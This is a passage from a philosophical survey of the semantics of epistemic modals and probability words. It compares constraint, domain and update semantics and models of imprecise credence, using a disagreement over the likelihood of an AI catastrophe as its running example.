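If sentences don't describe the world, asserting them can't just be saying how the world is. Swanson suggests that a speaker advises her listeners to conform to the constraint. Ana advises Ben to have a credence above one half in catastrophe, and Ben rejects her advice by saying "no". Swanson applies the same model to taste. Someone who isn't a realist about tastiness can say that the constraint for "Artichoke hearts are tastier than broccoli" is the set of preferences that rank artichoke hearts higher, and that the speaker advises others to have a preference in that set.

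Swanson acknowledges, though, that "advising" is too strong a word for some remarks. Someone who mentions that it might rain is hardly telling people what to think. Swanson proposes a general rule rather than a weak kind of advice for "might". Other things being equal, the wider the range of credences that would count as believing a sentence, the less authority a speaker claims by asserting it. "There might be a catastrophe" is compatible with almost any credence that isn't tiny, so a speaker who asserts it claims little authority. A speaker who says that there is a 37% chance of catastrophe claims a lot, because only one credence fits, or a narrow band if she is rounding. This may be why people so often ask where such numbers come from.

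The rule also bears on the eavesdropping cases that relativists rely on. In Swanson's version, a hired gunman leaves evidence that he is in Zurich, and one of the Red spies who find it says, "The gun for hire might be in Zurich." The other Red spies agree. A White spy who has been watching them knows that the gunman is in London, and tells his colleagues that the remark is false. Swanson suggests that when speakers claim little authority, lenient norms govern what they say. This explains well why the Red spy did nothing wrong, but less well why the White spy uses the word "false" when he could have said that the Red spies were badly informed.

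### What is left undone, and how Yalcin's theory compares

Under the 2010 handout's entry for "there is a 50% chance that", a state must have a credence of 0.5 in a proposition that every state in the embedded constraint is certain of. This works when the embedded sentence is "Al is tall", but not for "There is a 50% chance that there is a 50% chance that Al is tall". The only proposition that every state in the inner constraint is certain of is the one true in every world, and no coherent state gives that a credence of 0.5. Yet people do say things like "There's a fair chance that catastrophe is likely." One option is to apply the outer chance to a related proposition, such as that the evidence favours catastrophe, but this makes the embedded probability claim descriptive again. Another is to let people have credences in constraints themselves, which requires a richer model of the mind.

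How to treat conditionals inside conditionals is also an open question. Gibbard doubted that anyone could make sense of "If Kripke was there if Strawson was, then Anscombe was there." Swanson replies that the sentence is interpretable if Kripke goes to conferences with Strawson only when Kripke considers them important. The speaker could then mean that Anscombe goes to every conference Kripke considers important. But Swanson does not commit to a constraint for such sentences. Other constructions, such as "Few likely winners are tall", need more complex types of meaning than the basic theory provides.

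Constraints also aren't the whole meaning of modals. "They should be here by now, but they're not" is fine, but it becomes odd if "must" or "might" replaces "should." Swanson holds that all three words signal that the speaker is relying on an inference, but that only "must" and "might" also constrain credence. He therefore combines constraints with a theory on which modals depend on a set of premises. Yalcin's clause for "must" doesn't include a signal of inference, so it would need an addition to explain why a person looking at the rain doesn't say "It must be raining."

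| | Domain semantics | Constraint semantics |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence holds or fails at | A world and an information state | A credal state |
| The state belongs to | Anyone or no one, and it can consist of suppositions | A person |
| Accepting a plain sentence | It is true at every open world | The state marks it as believed |
| "Not" | Reverses truth at a world | Takes the states outside the constraint |
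| "Or" | One side must be true at each open world | Needs a disjunctive mixture |
| "If" | Changes the information state | Limits conditional probability, on one possible entry |
| "Suppose" | Replaces the information state | Not worked out in detail |
| The speaker | Puts a property of her state forward for others to share | Advises others to conform |

Yalcin's theory handles plain sentences more neatly. A state that leaves open whether Al is tall accepts neither "Al is tall" nor "Al is not tall", and the clause for "not" gives this result without any marks for belief. But the theory's treatment of "or" is as vulnerable as the union rule. Probability claims don't vary between the worlds a state leaves open, so a state accepts "Either there is a 60% chance or there is a 10% chance" only if it accepts one of the two claims. Carol's state accepts neither, so it doesn't accept the "or" sentence.

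Quantified sentences favor constraint semantics less than Swanson thinks. He argues that hedges inside them require the theory's extra complexity, but Yalcin's clause for "might" can apply to each square inch in turn, and is satisfied if some open world has paint there. The extra complexity is useful mainly where a quantifier acts like a disjunction and the speaker cannot say which case holds.

Yalcin has the clearer explanation of "It is not raining and it might be raining". In the handout's version of constraint semantics, "It is not raining" allows any credence in rain below 1, so a state with a credence of 0.5 fits both halves and the sentence is not a contradiction. The marks for belief help, because the first half then requires disbelief in rain. But a person may be able to disbelieve that it is raining and still give rain a credence of 0.01. If so small a credence is enough for "might",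 the sentence is still not a contradiction, so a defender of the theory has to make sure that it never is enough.

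## Update semantics: "probably" as a test, and as a proposal to other speakers

In domain semantics and constraint semantics, the meaning of a sentence is a condition that an information state or a credal state either meets or fails. In update semantics, it is an instruction for changing an information state. Veltman's slogan in *Defaults in Update Semantics* (1996) is that to know what a sentence means is to know how it changes the information state of anyone who accepts it. This suits conversation, where each remark can affect the next.

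### "Might" as a test

In the simplest version, an information state is a set of open worlds with no probabilities. The main clauses are as follows:

- "It is raining" removes the dry worlds.
- "Not A" removes the worlds that would survive an update with A.
- "A and B" updates the state with A, then updates the result with B.
- "Might A" leaves the state as it is if an update with A would leave at least one world. Otherwise it removes every world.

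"Might" is therefore a test that leaves a state unchanged if it passes and empties it if it fails. A state accepts a sentence when updating with it changes nothing. An empty state represents a breakdown. If a sentence would empty a person's state, she should reject the sentence or first give up something she thought she knew, and Veltman's rules don't cover how to give it up.

Suppose again that Ana is in her windowless room, with two worlds in her state, Wet and Dry. The state as a whole passes the test for "It might be raining". If we tested each world separately, Wet would pass and Dry would fail, and pooling the results would leave only Wet. "It is raining" gives the same result whether we check the worlds together or one at a time. Veltman concludes that there are no "might" worlds for a hearer to look for, because being possibly true is a feature of someone's knowledge of the world.

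Order matters too. In Veltman's example, somebody is knocking at the door, and a speaker says "Maybe it's John" and then "It's Mary." This is perfectly normal. But if the speaker goes on to say "Maybe it's John" again, she sounds silly. Ana's state behaves in the same way:

| | "It might be raining", then "It is not raining" | "It is not raining", then "It might be raining" |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Wet, Dry | Wet, Dry |
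| After one sentence | Wet, Dry | Dry |
| After both | Dry | Empty |

The examples so far are sequences of separate remarks. In Veltman's own system, "might" applies only to whole sentences, and the clause for "and" above comes from versions that also allow "might" inside longer sentences. In those versions, "It is not raining and it might be raining" empties every state, but "It might be raining and it is not raining" does not, even though both sound bad. Holliday and Mandelkern, in *Compatibility, compossibility, and epistemic modality*, treat conjunctions in either order as apparently contradictory, although Dorr and Hawthorne found some examples where the order makes a difference.

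*An Update on Epistemic Modals* (Willer 2015) explains this by separating consistency from coherence. A sequence of sentences is consistent if at least one state stays non-empty after updating with each of them in turn, and coherent if at least one non-empty state accepts them all. "It might be raining" followed by "It is not raining" is consistent but incoherent. Ana's state stays non-empty after both updates, but it then contains only Dry and no longer accepts "It might be raining". Updating with the whole conjunction a second time would leave her state empty. Willer assumes that to suppose something is to adopt a state that accepts it, so nobody can suppose the conjunction in either order. If people can coherently assert only what they can coherently suppose, asserting the conjunction will sound odd too.

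This is close to Yalcin's explanation, which also relies on no state accepting both halves of the conjunction. So the clause for "and" does little to explain why these conjunctions sound bad. The best evidence for order effects comes from separate remarks, where the speaker may have learned something in between.

The same clauses give a strange result when "not" applies to one of these conjunctions. Denying a contradiction should not change what someone accepts, but the online note *Veltman's Epistemic modals* points out that here it does. Suppose Ana has no idea about the weather and accepts "It is not the case that it might be raining and it is not raining." An update with the conjunction would leave only Dry, so "not" removes Dry and leaves Wet, and Ana comes to accept that it is raining.

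### Adding probabilities

Yalcin, in *Context Probabilism*, extends the system by giving each information state a probability function as well as a set of open worlds. The clauses become:

- A plain sentence removes the worlds where it is false, and the remaining probabilities scale up until they add up to 1.
- "Not A" removes the worlds that would survive an update with A, and the rest scale up in the same way.
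- "Probably A" leaves the state as it is if the worlds that would survive an update with A have a total probability above one half. Otherwise it empties the state.
- "If A, B" leaves the state as it is if, after an update with A, a further update with B would change nothing. Otherwise it empties the state.

"Catastrophe is likely" leaves Ana's state unchanged, because she gives catastrophe a probability of 0.60, and empties Ben's, because he gives it 0.08. "Catastrophe is not likely" has the opposite effect, because "not" removes whatever would survive the test for "likely", which is all of Ana's state and none of Ben's.

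For "If AI arrives early, catastrophe is likely", we first update with "AI arrives early", which removes the worlds where AI arrives later. Ana's reduced state passes the test for "likely", so her original state accepts the conditional. Ben's reduced state fails the test, so the conditional empties his original state.

These verdicts match those of domain semantics. But treating them as changes to a state reveals a gap, because every sentence with "might", "probably" or "if" at the front either leaves the state unchanged or empties it.

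### Why say something that passes the test?

People do learn from such sentences. In an example from Willer (2013), *Dynamics of Epistemic Modality*, Mary can't find John, and Alex tells her he might be at home. Mary says she will call him and check. She had never ruled out that he was at home, so on the test account Alex's remark did not change her state. Dekker, in *There is something about might*, notes that this reading of "might" can seem "rather vacuous", because people normally make assertions to add to what the participants share.

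Yalcin's thesis gives a version of the problem about belief. Frank is leaving for Topeka when he notices his umbrella, realises he has no idea whether it is raining there, and comes to believe that it might be. Rem lives in Rotterdam and hasn't thought about Topeka all year. Neither man's beliefs exclude rain in Topeka, so Veltman's model treats them alike. But only Frank believes that it might be raining there, and he didn't believe it before he saw the umbrella. Yalcin reports that Veltman had also noticed the problem.

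The problem is worse for "probably". If Ana tells someone with a credence of 0.40 that catastrophe is likely, her remark empties his state. If his credence is already 0.60, her remark leaves his state unchanged. Yet people often say this to raise a listener's credence from 0.40 to above one half.

Using a single probability space to represent what two people jointly take for granted causes another problem. Ana and Ben may never have discussed the weather in Topeka. But a single space gives rain there an exact probability, so they would both have to take that probability for granted, along with either that rain is likely or that it is not.

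### Willer's live possibilities

Willer answers that "might" can turn a possibility that a person's evidence merely leaves open into a live one, which she takes seriously when trying to find something out. For example, a person who sees a striped, horse-like animal usually concludes that it is a zebra. Her evidence doesn't exclude a cleverly disguised mule, but she ignores that possibility. If she began to take it seriously, she would have to exclude it before concluding that the animal was a zebra.

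Willer models this by representing a person's state as a collection of sets of worlds. Each set is one way of settling which worlds matter to the person's inquiry. A possibility is live if every set contains a world where it is true, and the person has ruled it out if no set does. If only some sets contain such a world, the possibility is compatible with the person's evidence but not live. "Might A" removes the sets that have no world where A is true.

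Suppose Mary's state contains the sets {Wet, Dry} and {Dry}. Rain is possible for her, but she isn't taking it seriously. If Alex says "It might be raining", his remark removes {Dry} and leaves {Wet, Dry}. Mary now takes rain seriously, and her state has changed without becoming empty. If he says "It is not raining" instead, each set loses its wet worlds, and only {Dry} remains.

The distinction also explains how people respond to "must". In Willer's example, Mary asks where Colin is, Alex says that he must be in Chicago, and she believes him, although she had not ruled out his being elsewhere. Another time, they pass Colin's house, and Alex sees the lights on and says that Colin must be at home. Mary objects that he might have gone out and forgotten to turn them off. On Veltman's clauses, with "must" meaning "not possibly not", she should have rejected both remarks, because both times she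 left open that Colin was elsewhere. On Willer's clauses, she rejects a "must" claim only when the contrary possibility is live for her. If Alex had said just "Colin is at home", it would have been odd for her to reply "No, he might be out", and Willer's theory predicts this too.

Yalcin's thesis offers a different solution to the problem of Frank and Rem: a belief state also records which distinctions the person has noticed. Frank's state distinguishes rain from no rain in Topeka, and Rem's does not. Willer objects that a person may have considered both sides of a question and still take only one of them seriously.

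Neither proposal is enough for "likely". Ana and Ben may both treat catastrophe as a live possibility and still give it very different probabilities. But Willer's technique of keeping several candidates and letting a sentence remove some of them also works with probabilities. Yalcin says an earlier version of it inspired his own rule.

### Common ground as a set of probability spaces

Yalcin applies the technique to conversation, starting from Robert Stalnaker's notion of common ground. Something is common ground in a group when everyone presupposes it and it is common knowledge that everyone does. Stalnaker represents the common ground as the set of worlds where everything the group presupposes is true. To assert a proposition is to propose adding it to the common ground. If the others accept, the worlds where it is false drop out of the set. Many theorists now model conversation as a changing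 body of shared information, and *Contextology* lists Yalcin among them.

Context probabilism is the view that the common ground may have probabilistic structure. Yalcin prefers the version in which the common ground is a set of probability spaces. A similar set can represent one person's uncertainty about what credence to have. When the group accepts a sentence, it discards every space that does not satisfy the sentence. If the group presupposes nothing about a proposition, its common ground contains a space for every probability the proposition could have.

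Suppose Ana and Ben's common ground contains just four spaces, which give catastrophe probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. For each space, the table also lists an invented probability of catastrophe if AI arrives early.

| Probability of catastrophe | The same, if AI arrives early | "Catastrophe is likely" | "Catastrophe is unlikely" | "If AI arrives early, catastrophe is likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
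| 0.1 | 0.3 | Discard | Keep | Discard |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Discard | Keep | Keep |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Keep | Discard | Keep |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | Keep | Discard | Keep |

If they accept "Catastrophe is likely", the spaces with 0.6 and 0.8 remain, and if they accept "Catastrophe is unlikely", the spaces with 0.1 and 0.3 remain. If they accept both, no spaces remain. But they can accept "Catastrophe is unlikely" together with the conditional, which leaves only the space with 0.3.

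Before anyone speaks, the group accepts neither "likely" nor "not likely", because the four spaces differ. This removes the unwanted commitments about the weather in Topeka. It also makes "likely" informative, because Ana's remark can remove two of the four spaces even if all four have the same open worlds and nobody gives up any possibility. Yalcin compares this with information theory, where a signal can carry information by changing the probabilities of possibilities as well as by eliminating some.

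Daniel Rothschild and Yalcin proved that an update system can do without special dynamic rules exactly when repeating a sentence has no further effect and the order of sentences doesn't matter. Yalcin's system meets both requirements, because each sentence keeps only the spaces that accept it, a set that doesn't depend on what was said before. The explanation of how "likely" informs people therefore doesn't depend on treating meanings as instructions, and a supporter of domain semantics can use it too.

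This account has a drawback. None of the four spaces accepts "There will be a catastrophe", so agreeing to that sentence would eliminate them all. A fuller common ground would also contain spaces where every open world has a catastrophe, and these would remain. But if Ana and Ben first agree that there might be a catastrophe and there might not, they remove every space that has settled the question. They can then no longer accept an answer without emptying the common ground. This is odd, since people who say that something might or might not happen usually expect to find out later.

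Yalcin considers another rule, on which a sentence updates each space separately and the group keeps whatever is not empty. All four spaces would survive the news of a catastrophe, each giving it a probability of 1. Order matters again on this rule, as it does in Willer's system, so "It is probably raining" followed by "It is not raining" would be acceptable. Yalcin thinks this sequence sounds bad, and counts that in favour of the original rule. It sounds bad if one speaker says both sentences without a pause, but fine if she looks out of the window in between. Perhaps neither rule should apply in every case, because the evidence for each comes from a different kind of conversation.

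### What Ben's "no" rejects

When Ana says "Catastrophe is likely", she proposes that she and Ben discard the spaces with 0.1 and 0.3. Ben rejects this proposal by saying "no", and when he adds "it's unlikely", he proposes discarding the spaces with 0.6 and 0.8 instead. Making both changes would leave no spaces in the common ground, so the two remarks conflict even though neither describes anybody's evidence.

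Yalcin's thesis also offers a rule for when a speaker can properly make or reject such a claim. If the participants are trying to share beliefs, a speaker can properly say that catastrophe is likely if their own belief state gives it a probability above one half, and can properly reject the claim if it doesn't. So Ana, at 0.60, can call catastrophe likely, and Ben, at 0.08, can reject her claim. Ana doesn't need to speak for evidence she has never seen, and Ben can reject her claim even if he considers her credence reasonable given what she has read.

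Agreement works the same way. Yalcin points out that two people can agree that it is probably raining while each rejects the other's grounds for thinking so. They might even disagree about what almost any given body of evidence makes probable. Their agreement is hard to explain if they are describing evidence, but easy to explain if it consists in both assigning a high probability to rain.

In Swanson's theory, Ana would be advising Ben about his credences. Here she proposes a change to the common ground, which they hold jointly, so the change fails if Ben refuses. All four spaces then remain, and Ana and Ben can still build on what they both accept, such as "There might be a catastrophe". If Ben accepted her proposal and wanted his own credence to match it, he would still have to choose a particular figure above one half. The rule for discarding spaces does not determine that figure, so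 he would face a version of Judy Benjamin's problem.

But a refusal isn't always a disagreement, since a person can turn down a dinner invitation without disagreeing about anything. How much Ben is refusing depends on what accepting Ana's proposal would commit him to.

### Conversational tone

The common ground can differ from shared belief, because people sometimes presuppose things for the sake of argument, as part of a story or to see what would follow. Yalcin therefore adds conversational tone, the attitude that everyone in the group is to take towards the common ground. It must be common knowledge in the group that they are to take this attitude, which could be knowledge, belief, suspicion, supposition or pretence.

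In most arguments about AI the tone is presumably belief, or something close to it. If Ben accepted "Catastrophe is likely" in such an argument, he would be accepting a view about what to believe, and would have to give up his credence of 0.08. Now suppose Ana and Ben join a planning exercise for governments, and the organiser begins, "Catastrophe is likely." The tone is supposition, so Ben can accept this and keep his credence at 0.08. The sentence has the same meaning in both conversations and makes the same change to the common ground, but Ben must take a different attitude towards the result.

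The tone of "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" supports Yalcin's reply, because the sentence sounds like a research finding. The title of a 1987 *Nature* article, "Late Antarctic spring might be caused by ozone depletion", also sounds like one. If "may" and "might" only placed a condition on what the participants presuppose, it would be hard to see why anyone would need research to make such claims.

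In such conversations, the tone is roughly to treat the common ground as what the relevant experts know, so the participants try to presuppose all and only what the experts know. The claim about Cheerios is then right only if the experts' knowledge leaves open that Cheerios reduce the risk, and a shopper can't settle that by consulting her own beliefs. The claim sounds factual because there is a fact about what the experts know, although on Yalcin's view the sentence only places a condition on information.

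This also explains how a person can be unsure whether something *might* be so. Someone can naturally say she doesn't know whether ozone depletion might be behind the late Antarctic spring. If she were consulting only her own information, she should be able to tell that it leaves the possibility open. Willer applies the same explanation to an example from Keith DeRose. Mary has heard that John is ill and asks whether it might be cancer. Alex says he doesn't know whether it might be, because the test results arrive tomorrow. A negative result would rule cancer out and a positive one would leave it open, so Alex is waiting for the result before he settles whether to take that possibility seriously.

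"Likely" can work this way too. If the people at a policy briefing want to presuppose only what specialists know, "AI catastrophe is likely" will sound like a finding, and a listener can sensibly say that she does not know whether it is likely. She would be unsure about the specialists' information, whatever her own credence in catastrophe.

Contextualists explain these sentences more directly, as descriptions of what the experts know. Yalcin can reply that his account gives "might" and "may" the same meaning here as after "suppose". But that meaning alone does not explain the remark about the Antarctic spring. The speaker is talking about her own ignorance, but "might" inside her sentence has to depend on the experts' information. Yalcin accepts that the relevant information must shift without any word to mark the change. He is not sure that any general principle governs such shifts, beyond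 the listener's effort to find a sensible interpretation. His theory can therefore allow for uses that sound factual, but does not predict when listeners will hear them that way.

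## Expressing imprecise credences and having no opinion

Ana and Ben have exact credences in catastrophe, but many people would struggle to give one and may just say, "I don't know whether there will be an AI catastrophe." People can say this in at least four states of mind. Eve has thought about it and considers catastrophe exactly as likely as not. Ravi puts the chance somewhere between 10% and 90% and can't narrow it down. Nora understands the question but has no view on how likely catastrophe is. Uma had never thought about it until somebody asked. A numerical answer can be ambiguous in the same way, since people say "fifty-fifty" both for even odds and for "I have no idea."

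| Person | State of mind | Formal model | A sentence that expresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | Even odds | One probability function, which gives catastrophe 0.5 | "Catastrophe is as likely as not." |
| Ravi | A range | A set of functions, which give it every value from 0.1 to 0.9 | "The chance is between 10% and 90%. It might be that catastrophe is likely, and it might be that it's unlikely." |
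| Nora | No view on how likely it is | A set of functions, which give it every value between 0 and 1 | "It might happen, but there's no saying how likely it is." |
| Uma, before the question | Never considered it | A function that gives it no value | None |

### A mind as a set of probability functions

A set of probability spaces can represent what a group takes for granted, and many philosophers also use one to represent a single person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, in which each function represents one member's opinions. The person accepts a sentence when every member accepts it. Ravi therefore accepts "There is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe" but not "Catastrophe is likely", because some members of his committee give catastrophe a probability below one half. When he learns something, each member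 updates on it separately.

Eve and Ravi would also choose differently. Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options, which means judging them equally good, from being undecided, which involves no such judgment. Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so suppose instead that someone can choose between $100 if AI arrives early and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. A person whose credence in early arrival is exactly 0.5 is indifferent, so adding a dollar to the coin prize will make her choose the coin. A person whose credences run from 0.1 to 0.9 may still be undecided after the dollar is added.

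*Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) describes two reasons why someone might give a range of probabilities. One is that they have an exact credence but can't identify it or don't have time to work it out. Someone with five seconds to say how probable it is that 1,000 fair coin tosses will produce 425 heads might answer "less than 1%". The other is that the credence itself is inexact, which may be a reasonable response to the evidence. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in an unknown proportion. A person's credence that a random ball is black should be 0.3. For blue, the evidence shows only that at most 70 balls are blue. Some philosophers conclude that any exact credence from 0 to 0.7 is permissible, and others that the right credence is the whole range.

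Why Ravi gives a range matters to an expressivist. If his credence is exact but he doesn't know it, "between 10% and 90%" is partly a guess about himself. If his credence is inexact, the sentence can express it directly. Even then the limits seem too sharp, since Ravi would find it hard to defend 10% over 11%. Lyon compares credences to clouds, which have no precise edges, and treats sets of probability functions as imperfect models of credences.

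Ravi and Nora respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both learn something that, according to every member of their sets, is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is if none is coming. Updating multiplies each member's odds on catastrophe by ten. Ravi's lowest figure rises from 0.10 to about 0.53 and his highest from 0.90 to about 0.99, so he now accepts "Catastrophe is likely". Nora's figures all rise too, but they still fill the whole range between 0 and 1, because for any figure in that range, some member started low enough to end up there. She still has no view on how likely catastrophe is. Lyon discusses a difficulty of this kind, which critics raise against the model, as the problem of inductive learning. It suggests that few people are quite like Nora, since strong evidence would move most people who claim to have no view.

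Giving Nora a single credence would be simpler, and Yalcin mentions a method for conversations that would do this. It replaces a set of spaces with the one that has the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. The result depends on which possibilities Nora distinguishes. If she distinguishes only catastrophe and no catastrophe, she gets 0.5, like Eve. If she distinguishes extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction, and neither, each gets one third. Catastrophe then has a probability of two thirds, and she has to call it likely, although she has learned nothing about AI.

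### "Not likely" and not accepting "likely"

A set of probability functions may accept neither "Catastrophe is likely" nor "Catastrophe is not likely", unlike a single function that gives catastrophe a value. The set accepts "not likely" only if every member gives catastrophe one half or less, but one such member is enough to stop it from accepting "likely". Ben and Eve accept "Catastrophe is not likely", while Ravi and Nora accept neither sentence.

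Ravi can truthfully report, "I don't accept that catastrophe is likely." If he said "Catastrophe is not likely", he would be expressing an opinion he doesn't have. Everyday English makes the two easy to confuse, because "I don't think it's likely" usually means "I think it's not likely", so Ravi could sound like Ben if he said it.

Finding a sentence that fits Ravi but not Ana is harder. Ana also accepts "The chance is between 10% and 90%", since she puts it at 60%. If a set accepts a sentence only when every member does, anyone with just one of Ravi's functions will accept whatever he accepts. To express his indecision, he needs a sentence about the whole set. One solution is a rule on which he accepts "It might be that catastrophe is likely" if at least one member accepts "Catastrophe is likely". He then accepts both this and "It might be that catastrophe is unlikely", whereas no single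 function accepts both. In Yalcin's original theory, by contrast, "might" adds nothing before "likely".

Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, gives examples that both support and complicate this rule. Detectives are trying to identify a masked murderer. A few experts think it is probably John, but most think it is probably Mary. A detective who can't decide whom to trust could say, "It might be the case that it is probably John." If she had to choose, she could follow the majority and say, "It is not the case that it is probably John." But she couldn't say both together. The rule explains why the two statements conflict, but not why an undecided detective may make the second. Moss's explanation is that she would be in a different frame of mind for each remark.

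Moss also shows that someone with an exact credence can talk this way. Liem's father has noted the colour of Liem's shirt on 800 days, and it was green on 500 of them. A friend has noted it on eight days, and it was green on five. Both have a credence of 0.625 that Liem is wearing green today. But the father can say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green, while the friend would do better to say that it "might be probable". The father has more evidence, and new evidence would change his credence less. "It might be that catastrophe is likely" may therefore express either a range of credences or an exact credence based on little evidence.

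As with Swanson's raffle, the father can't be talking about objective chance. Liem has already chosen a shirt, and his father can call green "definitely likely" even though he isn't almost certain that the shirt is green.

### Questions a person has never considered

Before the question, Uma is like Rem, who hadn't thought about Topeka all year. In the thesis, Yalcin represents the distinctions a person has noticed as a partition of all the possible worlds into non-overlapping cells. Some of the cells are open, and their probabilities add up to 1. The person's state classifies a proposition if no cell mixes worlds where it is true with worlds where it is false. The probability of a classified proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the open cells where it is true, and an unclassified proposition has no probability.

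Suppose now that Uma wonders only whether AI will arrive early. Her partition has two cells, "early" and "later", and she gives each 0.5. Both cells contain some worlds with a catastrophe and some without, so her state doesn't classify catastrophe. Yalcin adds that "might", "must" and "probably" presuppose that the state classifies the proposition they apply to. Uma therefore accepts none of "Catastrophe is likely", "Catastrophe is not likely" and "There might be a catastrophe". Nora accepts the last of these. Nora's state is closer to suspended judgment, which Bowen (2021) argues is a definite attitude that imprecise credences should represent.

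Uma can't express her state in any sentence, because if she says "I have never considered whether AI will cause a catastrophe", she is already considering it. Other people can report her state, but she can do so only later. Yalcin suggests that speakers often use "might" to draw attention to a possibility that listeners have overlooked. If Ana tells Uma that there might be a catastrophe, Uma can divide each of her two cells into worlds with a catastrophe and worlds without one. Ordinary conditioning can't do this, because it only redistributes probabilities that she already has. Afterwards she may be like Eve, Ravi or Nora.

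In this model too, a cell can be open and have zero probability, like the exact point where a dart lands. Similarly, someone who is certain that AI better than human experts will arrive in the next century, and who spreads her credence smoothly over that time, gives each exact instant a probability of zero. If "might" meant "has more than zero probability", she would have to say of every instant that AI can't arrive then, although she is certain that it will arrive at one of them.

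### "Probably p or probably q"

A person who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, can say "It's likely heads or it's likely tails" without accepting either half. Yu (2014), in *Epistemic modals under disjunction*, points out that domain semantics wrongly predicts that she must accept one of them, as it did with Carol's "60% or 10%". Rothschild (2012), in *Expressing Credences*, argues that such problems affect any reasonable account of how people ascribe graded judgments, expressivist or not, and suggests that a suitable model of imprecise credences can solve them. In the version Yu considers, a belief state is a set of probability spaces, and a person accepts "A or B" when every space in her set accepts at least one of the two, even if some accept only A and others only B.

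Suppose Tess has heard from two experts, and her set has just two members, one giving catastrophe a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. "Catastrophe is likely" is true on the first, and "Catastrophe is unlikely" is true on the second. "Either catastrophe is likely or it is unlikely" is therefore true on both, so Tess accepts it, although she accepts neither half.

This result depends on what kinds of sets the theory allows. Many theorists assume that the sets are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of any two of their members. Lyon makes this assumption for simplicity and notes that it is controversial. The equal average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, which is neither likely nor unlikely, so a convex set that includes both figures doesn't accept Tess's sentence. More generally, any convex set with members above and below 0.5 also has a member at exactly 0.5. A convex set therefore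 accepts "likely or unlikely" only if it accepts one of the two disjuncts, and the original problem returns. "Either catastrophe is likely or it is *not* likely" avoids the problem because 0.5 counts as not likely, which leaves no gap between the disjuncts.

One reason to include averages is that if Tess thinks either expert may be right, and nothing rules out giving them equal weight, 0.5 seems a reasonable credence. Lyon makes a similar point about the urn. It must contain a whole number of blue balls, but a credence of 0.305 in blue would be reasonable for someone who thought a coin toss had decided between 30 and 31.

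But averaging can also fail to preserve something that all the members agree on. Suppose one member gives heads 0.8 on each of two coin tosses, another gives it 0.2, and both treat the tosses as independent. They then give two heads 0.64 and 0.04 respectively. The average function gives heads 0.5 on each toss but gives two heads 0.34, instead of the 0.25 that independence requires. Someone who is sure that the tosses are independent therefore has a reason not to include the average.

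The simplest repair is to stop requiring convexity. Tess, who has ruled out even odds, then accepts "either likely or unlikely", while Ravi, who hasn't ruled them out, does not, which seems right.

Sets don't help, however, when the speaker's probabilities are exact. *Choice points for a Modal Theory of Disjunction* (Cariani 2016) gives an example in which Meg has parachuted to a random point on the Iberian peninsula. The probability that she is in Spain is about 0.85, and the probability that she is in Portugal about 0.15. Most speakers accept "Either Meg is in Spain or it's likely that she's in Portugal". They also accept that it isn't likely that she's in Portugal, but they don't conclude that she is in Spain. On the account with sets, they would have to conclude this, since every member of the set that accepts the "or" sentence and rejects its second half must accept the first.

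Three other repairs change the rule for "or" or for "likely":

- Nathan Klinedinst and Daniel Rothschild propose that listeners judge the second half on the assumption that the first is false. If Meg isn't in Spain, she is almost certainly in Portugal, so the sentence is acceptable. But assuming that heads is not likely doesn't make tails likely for someone who gives each 0.5, so the rule needs an extension for the biased coin. Cariani argues that the extension they offer has shortcomings.
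- *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals* proposes that a state supports "A or B" if we can split its worlds into two groups, one supporting A and the other supporting B. For the coin, the groups are the worlds where the bias favours heads and those where it favours tails. Applied to "likely" without further limits, this is too permissive. Anybody who leaves catastrophe open can split her worlds into those with a catastrophe and those without, so even Eve would accept "either likely or unlikely". Swanson's disjunctive mixtures need a similar restriction.
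- Yu has doubts about both sets and the Klinedinst–Rothschild rule, and proposes instead that "likely" depends on a partition that the context makes salient. One way to develop this is to say that "likely heads" is true at a world if heads is likely given the cell that contains that world. If the cells are the two kinds of bias, one half of the sentence is true at every world.

Yu's proposal fits the way people talk about AI. Someone might say that catastrophe is either likely or unlikely, depending on how hard advanced AI is to control. But if "likely" works here as it does in the coin example, whether catastrophe is likely varies from world to world, and "Catastrophe is likely" is a claim about which kind of world this is. An expressivist who adopts Yu's proposal has to accept that some uses of "likely" are descriptive.

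### A range against a number inside it

Suppose somebody asks Ana and Ravi for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI catastrophe. Ana says 60%, and Ravi says between 10% and 90%. *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals* explains disagreement between two people by the fact that no single person's beliefs could make both their remarks appropriate. By this standard, Ana and Ravi don't disagree, because someone who thinks the probability is 60% could say both things. If Ben says 8%, he does disagree with Ravi, because 8% is outside Ravi's range.

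Still, Ravi doesn't accept Ana's figure. He doesn't accept "Catastrophe is likely" either, so he could reject it under Yalcin's rule for conversation, which lets people reject claims they don't accept. But if he said "No, it isn't", he would sound as if he had a low credence. "I wouldn't go that far" would be more accurate. The rule works well for exact credences, because anyone with an exact credence who doesn't accept "likely" accepts "not likely". For ranges, the rule needs to distinguish declining a claim from denying it.

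Ravi could go further and say, "It might be that catastrophe is unlikely." On the rule that makes such sentences depend on the whole set, nobody with Ana's single figure could accept this, so she and Ravi now conflict. But they may not disagree about any fact about AI. They could be like the philosophers who know the same things about the urn but differ over whether a credence in blue should be a number or a range. Ravi, unlike Ana, thinks the evidence doesn't permit an exact figure. And if he does have an exact credence that he can't identify, it could even be 60%.

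Lyon argues for giving a best estimate along with a range, and presents evidence that this makes pooled credences more accurate. Suppose Ravi says "between 10% and 90%, but probably nearer 30%". His estimate gives him a reason to lean against Ana's claim that catastrophe is likely, which his range alone did not. A survey that asks for a single number can't record both the range and the estimate. It would also record the same 50% for Eve, who settled on even odds after weighing the matter, and for anyone who simply chose the middle of a range.

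## The embedding problem

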